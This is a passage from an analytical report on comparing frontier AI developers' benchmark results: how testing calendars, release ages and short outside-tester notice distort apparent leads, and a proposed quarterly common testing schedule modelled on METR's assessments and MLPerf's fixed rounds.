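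months between tests = the smaller of 6 and 12 × ln 4 / ln g

Developers A and B both start with a test in month 0. A's effective compute grows 28-fold a year, so it increases fourfold every 5 months, and A tests each time it does. B's grows ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic uses as an illustration in its policy. B would need 7.6 months for a fourfold increase, so it reaches the six-month limit first and tests then.

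| Test | A's date | B's date | Months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 5 | Month 6 | 1 |
| 2 | Month 10 | Month 12 | 2 |
| 3 | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 |
| 4 | Month 20 | Month 24 | 4 |
| 5 | Month 25 | Month 30 | 5 |

A comparison of the latest results can favor either developer, depending on when it is made. In month 11, A's latest result is from month 10 and B's is from month 6, which gives A four extra months of progress. Just after month 24, A's latest result is from month 20 and B's is from month 24, so B has four extra months. Both developers test in month 30, but their test dates then diverge again. Neither developer has broken the rule or tried to gain from it.

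The newer judgments make testing dates even harder to predict, because two companies can disagree about how big an improvement must be to count as significant.

### Why the calendar rules don't line up

Developers that test at fixed intervals may not finish the work in time. In its first year under the old policy, Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic (2026) explains that the delay gave its teams time to get better performance out of the models, and that it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The extension was probably the right choice for accuracy, since rushed tests tend to underrate models, but it also allowed results to get twice as old.

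Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, and each describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The information in one report can therefore be seven months old by the time the next appears. The extra analyses of individual models provide some newer information in the meantime.

OpenAI's six-month check has exceptions. The company won't update its report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it considers the model similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Under the last exception, the timing again depends on OpenAI's release schedule rather than the six-month interval.

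Frontier developers also release models so often that a six-month deadline rarely arrives before the next release. Of the six developers whose release ages were compared earlier, only xAI and Meta went more than six months without a new best score between June 2025 and August 2026.

No current rule requires different developers to produce results in the same period. Anthropic and OpenAI both have six-month limits, but each company counts from its own last report. The summaries required by SB 53 come closest to a common schedule, because every large developer must submit them every three months by default. But a developer can set another reasonable schedule, and the summaries go to the state government, not the public, and cover risks from internal use rather than benchmark scores.

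### How long outside testers have had

When outsiders test a model before release, they work to the developer's schedule. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* has enough dates to show how much notice they got for six models:

| Model | First known outside access | Days before release | Time one tester had |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 9 | 6 days (METR) |
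| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 28 | 3 weeks (METR) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 7 | Less than a week (AISI) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 11 | 8 days (AISI) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 12 | 3 working days (AISI) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 21 | 8 days (SecureBio) |

The same document gives the length of access or testing for several other models. METR had access to GPT-4.5 for 7 days, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about a week and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks. OpenAI and METR report different lengths for o3 and o4-mini, with OpenAI giving 15 days and METR three weeks. The longest period was for GPT-4o, whose outside testers seem to have had about two and a half months before its release in May 2024. Google's only entry, for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, is "a number of weeks".

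Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR got access to GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before release, although its work took only three weeks of that. No other test in the table lasted even half as long as the Code recommends. If the US government used its full 30 days, it would meet the European standard, since 30 days usually contain 20 to 22 business days.

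Testers given short notice may produce no result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before release. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

The access dates also narrow Anthropic's possible internal lead with Claude Mythos Preview, which was 58 days minus the time OpenAI's staff had GPT-5.5 Pro before its release. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, started testing GPT-5.5 on 2 April, 21 days before release. If the Pro version was also ready by then, Anthropic was at most 37 days ahead. This limit is uncertain because the version SecureBio tested may have been weaker than the released one.

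### Amodei's proposal for a waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive wants some of these decisions set by law. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Government agencies or authorized third parties would test models and could block unsafe ones. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.

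The other two principles concern speed. Developers would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build a more advanced successor. Regulators could also block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if their safeguards were too weak. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research.

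Critics accuse companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit themselves and keep competitors out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had already acknowledged that accusation in September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a version of the accusation from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil. Le Pogam argues that rules designed for companies with many lawyers let incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for overseeing the regulators.

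The objection is much stronger against the testing rules than against the wait. Anthropic can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a newcomer that has just reached the frontier, and its experience would give it a head start in shaping the standards. A wait hurts the leader more. If the law copied Anthropic's version, which covers only models that advance the frontier, a company with a new best model would have to wait while its rivals kept working. Amodei himself says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so 90 days could use up most of a lead.

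Others doubt that the rules would be strict enough. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that the major developers already test before release and have outsiders do so too, and asks how a law would give those tests real consequences. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check its 14-day wait, or the six-week delay it has announced for training its next model. The public can't check either one, and the same is true of nearly every internal date a developer reveals, but an evaluator with real access to the company's records could check both.

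The wait wouldn't directly delay a new model's release, because it restricts only the model's use inside the company. A developer could start selling the model on the first day. The wait would instead delay the next model. Suppose two equally good developers each release a model every four months, two months apart from each other, so the one with the newer model always appears two months ahead. If neither can make progress without its newest model's help, a wait of two to three months lengthens the time between each developer's releases to six or seven months. The false lead then grows to between 3 and 3.5 months, but it stays at about 2.3 points on the ECI if each generation still brings the same gain. The real effect would be smaller, since staff can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

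Mandatory outside tests would give every covered model an independent result near its release, instead of two months later or never. They could also make release delays longer and more uneven, because one model might pass in a week while another waited for better safeguards. The risk assessments before internal use may be more valuable for comparisons, because they would create an official record of roughly when each model became available to staff. Regulators could publish those dates after a delay. But each assessment would still begin when a developer had a model ready, so getting rivals' results from the same period would require a separate rule.

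## What testing schedule would make results comparable over time?

No rule requires developers to produce results in the same period, so a common schedule would have to come from independent testers or an agreement between the developers.

Testers could run every model at its release with one shared harness, or wait and retest all developers' released models on one date. They could also go inside the companies and test each developer's best internal model during the same fixed period, called a common assessment window. Another option is to set dated exams with new questions that no model has seen.

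### Which errors each design removes

Suppose developers A and B are equally good, but B appears six months ahead. One month of this false lead comes from a harness that B tuned for its own model. Another comes from a correction to the benchmark, made after A's test but before B's, that raised scores. The other four months arise because A's latest release is three months older than B's and A held its model back for a month longer. The table shows how many months of false lead remain under each design.

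| Source of the false lead | Developers' own tests | Shared harness at release | Released models retested together | Internal models in one window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's tuned harness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correction to the benchmark | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Release age | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Release delay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Retesting the released models together uses the same version of the test and the same software for both. But A's entry is still a model it released months ago. The remaining four months are the differences in release age and release delay from the formula for apparent lag. Testing internal models removes both differences, because the testers no longer have to wait for a release.

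A joint retest is still the right design for customers, who can only buy what is on sale, but it can't show which company is ahead in research.

Internal models also improve in steps, though smaller ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. At that pace, a developer about to finish a model could look a month or two behind an equally good rival that has just finished one. A developer could also submit a weaker model than its best for testing, and only someone with access to its records would notice.

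Dated exams aren't in the table because they address a different problem, which is that test questions can end up in the training data. Testers can give a dated exam to released models or to internal ones, and that choice determines whether the time since a model's release distorts the result.

### METR's two exercises

METR has come closest to assessing different developers' internal models in a common window, although its purpose was to assess risk, not to rank developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals instead of one model at a time. The first window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and private information about how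 they used and monitored AI.

A developer's best model can change even within a four-week window. Anthropic's staff first got Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, eight days after the window opened, so Anthropic's best model probably changed before the window closed. A schedule for comparing developers would need a cutoff date as well as a window.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. They could have information about themselves redacted or anonymized. Until a company approved any disclosure, it could leave the exercise without METR telling anyone, so a company that expected to look bad could have withdrawn without readers knowing.

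The public report named the four participants and attributed some findings to individual companies, such as those from a test of Anthropic's monitoring. But METR chose not to invite comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety, so readers can't use the report to rank them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of companies much more promising for judging misalignment risk than testing single models at release.

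METR says its second exercise ran from August to October 2026. A German repost of its summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives the exact dates as 12 August to 29 October. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, covered only one company this time. METR had deeper access than before, which included benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for future ones and interviews with staff.

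METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted information, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR says Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could report its more detailed estimates.

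The two exercises are good evidence that outsiders can get access to unreleased models on a date unrelated to a launch. They are much weaker evidence that developers would accept a published comparison, and the second included no other developer to compare with Anthropic.

### MLPerf's fixed rounds

Hardware companies have accepted published comparisons on a common schedule for years. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models, not how capable the models are. MLPerf's entrants have the same reasons as AI developers to publish results at a convenient moment.

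MLCommons sets a calendar each year and aims for two rounds of training tests and two of inference tests (inference means running a finished model). In 2022, one inference round had a deadline of 5 August and a publication date of 31 August. In the standard timeline, planning begins 28 weeks before the deadline, the benchmark code is complete 16 weeks before it, and even bug fixes are barred in the final four weeks.

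Entrants can submit at most an hour late, except in emergencies such as hurricanes. Each company must review at least one other company's entry, and MLCommons then publishes all the results at once. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* forbid entrants from publishing earlier and allow comparisons only between compatible versions of a test. Anyone who runs a test outside the official process must label the result "unverified".

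MLPerf also lets a company enter an unreleased product as a "Preview", but the company must make it available and enter it again by the next round or the first round after 140 days, whichever is later. If it doesn't, or if the later result is worse by more than noise, MLCommons marks the Preview result invalid. A similar rule would probably have invalidated the ARC-AGI-1 scores that OpenAI's o3 got in December 2024, since the released version scored much lower.

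AI testers shouldn't copy the withdrawal period in MLPerf's schedule. MLPerf's organizers send entrants a summary of the results half an hour after the deadline, and entrants can withdraw their own results until 19 days later. A company can therefore see how it compares with its rivals before it decides whether to have its results published.

Keeping some tests from one round to the next makes progress measurable. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports that on one such test, which had 24 entrants, the best systems improved by up to 50% in six months in some scenarios. The same round added tests for newer kinds of models.

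### The olympiads of 2025 and 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six new problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42. Willison notes that the two models solved the same five problems.

These models' release dates could have been months apart. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI expected to keep its model private for "many months", while Google hoped to get its own to trusted testers very soon. But both models attempted the same exam problems in the same week, and they solved the same number.

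Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced their IMO results under different conditions. Davies (2025) reports in *Did Google DeepMind or OpenAI win gold* that the IMO confirmed Google's result, while OpenAI, which had not entered, published its own. Google had also given its model extra training on mathematical problems, along with a collection of good solutions and some general hints for the IMO. OpenAI said it hadn't optimized its model for the contest.

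The companies then argued about when they were allowed to announce their results. OpenAI published its results on 19 July, after the closing ceremony, and Google followed on 21 July. Harmonic, another AI company that took part, said the IMO's board had asked companies to wait until 28 July, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that an organizer had asked the company to wait only until after the ceremony. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company had waited out of respect for the board's original request.

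Both accounts could be true if the board sent its request only to companies that had officially entered. Harmonic kept to 28 July, so results from a single exam were due to come out over nine days. That spread isn't evidence of a difference in capability, and a written publication time covering every company would have prevented the argument.

At the 2026 contest in Shanghai, AI companies got the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit answers within a time limit, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. The organizers graded the answers. They banned all human help during the test, including choosing between several solutions from the same system, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026).

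Two Chinese companies, Huawei and RedNote, announced perfect scores of 42. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that RedNote's model was still in beta when the news came out on 22 July, two days after the contest ended. Deedy Das, an American investor, then gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and reported 42 for all four. Those scores are less reliable because AI agents based on Claude did the grading, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026).

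Six models got perfect scores on the IMO, so their scores can't rank them. The computing power and number of attempts each system needed might have separated them, but Huawei and RedNote didn't publish either figure. The IMO is a good example of how to keep questions secret, but it is no longer hard enough to show which model leads.

Exams also vary in difficulty. Students needed 35 points for a gold medal in 2025 but only 29 in 2026, which suggests that the 2026 paper was harder. The rise in the top AI score from 35 to 42 may therefore understate the progress. A tester could check by giving the 2026 paper to a model from 2025, whose training ended before anyone wrote the questions. Giving the 2025 paper to a 2026 model doesn't work, because the model may have trained on the answers.

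### A quarterly schedule

A workable schedule could combine access to internal models like METR's, deadlines like MLPerf's and some new questions in every round. The dates below are for a round that opens on 11 January 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November | Testers publish the list of tests, the harness, the budgets and the scoring rules |
| 14 December | Testers stop making changes and publish the list of entrants |
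| 11 January | Cutoff: each developer enters its best internal model and its best released model |
| 11–22 January | Testers run the entrants and the anchor models |
| 22 February | Testers publish all results for released models at the same hour |
| 12 April | Testers publish the results for internal models as the next round opens |

Testing once a year would be too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) say they had to update their yearly safety report early, after the best score on the very hard test Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5% to 25% within the year. Monthly rounds would mostly measure noise, because the frontier rises only about 1.2 ECI points in a month, less than the typical error of 2.1 points assumed earlier for the difference between two scores. In a quarter it rises about 3.5 points, which is more than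 that error.

Committing to a list of benchmarks in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, stops testers from picking the results they like. The list should also specify the programming interface that connects the model to the test, the set of problems, any model that does the grading, and the websites an agent may not visit. Epoch AI mentions that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one agent test depending on the interface, and OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of technical trouble. Testers can announce the subject and number of secret questions without revealing the questions.

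Anchor models are old models that testers run again in every round to show whether the test itself has changed. Suppose three anchors score 40%, 52% and 61% in January and 43%, 54% and 65% in April. They haven't improved, so the test has become about 3 points easier. If a developer's best score rises from 70% to 78% over the same period, about 5 of the 8 points are real. (Near the top or bottom of a test, a flat correction is too crude, and the testers should use the anchors to estimate its new difficulty with an item response model.)

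Open-weight models make the best anchors (the models retested in each round for comparison), because testers can keep a copy that no company can alter or withdraw. Testers should replace anchors one at a time so that consecutive rounds share most of them. Retesting anchors won't detect leaked questions, because a new model trained on the answers will score higher while the anchors' scores stay the same. Each round therefore needs some new questions too.

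Every model needs the same budget, but setting it in tokens favors expensive models, while setting it in dollars favors cheap ones. Testers could run each model under both kinds of budget and publish both scores. Readers could then see whether a model's lead depends on spending more.

Repeated runs reduce the luck in a single attempt. If one run has a typical error of 3 points, the gap between two models with n runs each has an error of

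3 × √(2/n)

which is 4.2 points for one run, 1.5 for eight and 0.75 for 32. Testers usually average 8 to 32 runs on short tests like GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI. Repetition doesn't fix a test with too few questions, because another set of questions could still favor the other model.

### An example record

A record of every relevant date for each score may be the most useful part of the schedule and the easiest to produce. The invented entry below shows how a record might look at the end of April 2027.

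| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | A-9, third checkpoint, from developer A |
| End of training | 2 December 2026 |
| Internal availability | 14 December 2026 |
| Cutoff date | 11 January 2027 |
| Test dates | 13–19 January 2027 |
| Announcement and limited release | 9 February 2027 |
| General release | 2 March 2027 |
| Publication of this score | 12 April 2027 |
| Test and harness | Round 1 coding test, standard harness |
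| Budget and runs | 5 million tokens per task, 8 runs |
| Score | 61.4%, standard error 1.1 |
| Change in anchor models since the last round | +1.0 point |
| Score on the last round's scale | 60.4% |
| Best released model at the cutoff | A-8, general release 20 August 2026, 54.0% |
| Retest of the released A-9 | April round, 59.9% on the same scale as the 60.4% |

Someone with this record can calculate the delays that today's comparisons omit. A's staff had used A-9 for 28 days by the cutoff, and the public got it 78 days after the staff did. A-8 was 144 days old in January, so a ranking of released models would have put A 7.4 points below what it could already do. The retest also shows that A didn't enter a stronger version than it later sold, since a drop of half a point is well within the noise.

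### Objections to a common schedule

Cost is the easiest objection to quantify. Suppose eight developers enter two models each and the testers add three anchors, for a total of 19 models. If each model attempts 300 tasks eight times, it makes 2,400 attempts. A round would cost about $350,000 at the $7.76 per task that Gemini 4 Carbon cost on the Artificial Analysis index, or about $1.2 million at the $26.54 per task that Claude Fable 5.2 cost at its highest setting.

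Four rounds a year would then cost between $1.4 million and $4.8 million, not counting salaries or the cost of new questions. For comparison, METR said it could use about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026. Developers could easily afford these rounds, and some already give METR free access and tokens. But free tokens leave testers dependent on the companies they test, so pooled or public money would be better.

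Companies also have reasons to keep internal scores secret. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's second exercise. He said the details of what was speeding up the company's research were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A benchmark score reveals much less than that, and a three-month delay makes it even less valuable, but rivals would still learn that a stronger model exists. Some developers will refuse to disclose their scores for that reason.

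The questions need protection too, because an internal model will usually run on its developer's own computers, where the developer can see them. Testers can use secret questions once and then retire them. The developer then sees them only after the cutoff, too late to train the model it has entered on them.

A shared testing schedule raises competition law problems if rivals use it to exchange plans or agree on release dates. An independent tester can collect the scores and withhold each company's results from the others until publication, which MLPerf doesn't do. The schedule should also fix only when models are tested, leaving each company free to release at any time. These measures lower the legal risk but don't remove it, since a published score for an unreleased model is still a hint about a coming product.

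A deadline might also tempt developers to rush a model or withhold one. Rushing gains little, because two weeks of ordinary progress add about half an ECI point. But a company could skip the safety review that precedes internal use to make the cutoff, so the rules should accept only models that have passed that review. A developer could also hide its best model by leaving it out. Outsiders could discover this later, but only if they can verify that the model was available internally before the cutoff.

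Publication deadlines also need penalties. MLCommons gives organizations that violate its rules three business days to take down improper claims and can ban them from later rounds. The organizers of the International Mathematical Olympiad had no such power over OpenAI, which hadn't entered the competition.

Fixed testing windows will miss sudden improvements between rounds. A model released the day after the cutoff has to wait three months for a common test, and its developer may look a whole generation behind until then. Testers could publish a provisional score sooner, labeled as outside the window. The average over four rounds is also a much better measure of a developer's position than any single round.

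Two weeks may be too short to measure a new model's abilities. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress if the time horizon doubles every 131 days. More time would have helped only partly, because just 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer.

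A common window at least gives testers the same short time with every developer's model. They could run each model once with the standard harness and once with the setup its developer recommends, and test it again three months later, when they know it better. If its score rises by more than the anchors' scores do, the first result was too low, and the record should show both results.

The strongest objection is that showing which company leads would speed up a race. A company may cut corners if it learns that it is behind or that its rivals are level with it. METR avoided comparisons in its first exercise partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. But companies and investors already react to rankings every week, and a false six-month lead can cause as much alarm as a real one. Delaying publication and reporting scores in wide bands would help, but nobody has tested whether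 accurate comparisons calm competitors or spur them on.

### What readers can do without a new schedule

Anyone comparing developers today can start by stating whether they date models by announcement, limited release or general release, since a claim like "Google was behind OpenAI in May" could refer to any of the three. When a model has two public dates, as o3 and Claude Mythos Preview do, it is worth giving the result for both.

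It also helps to compare models of about the same release age. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days apart in November 2026, so timing accounts for only about 0.3 ECI points of any difference between them. When no such pair exists, a rough correction is

adjusted gap = score gap − rate of progress × difference in release age

On 28 May 2026, Epoch AI's refit moved GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2.7 points to 6.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 63 days older, and scores usually rise by 2.4 points in that time. Adjusting for age reduces the lead to 0.3 points before the refit and 3.8 after it.

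The result is best reported as a range. Based on general release dates, Google's public models were 2.3 to 5.3 months behind OpenAI's on the ECI that day. Correcting for release age reduces the gap to between about a week and a little over three months. Neither range includes the error in the scores or any difference in how long the two companies had held their models back.
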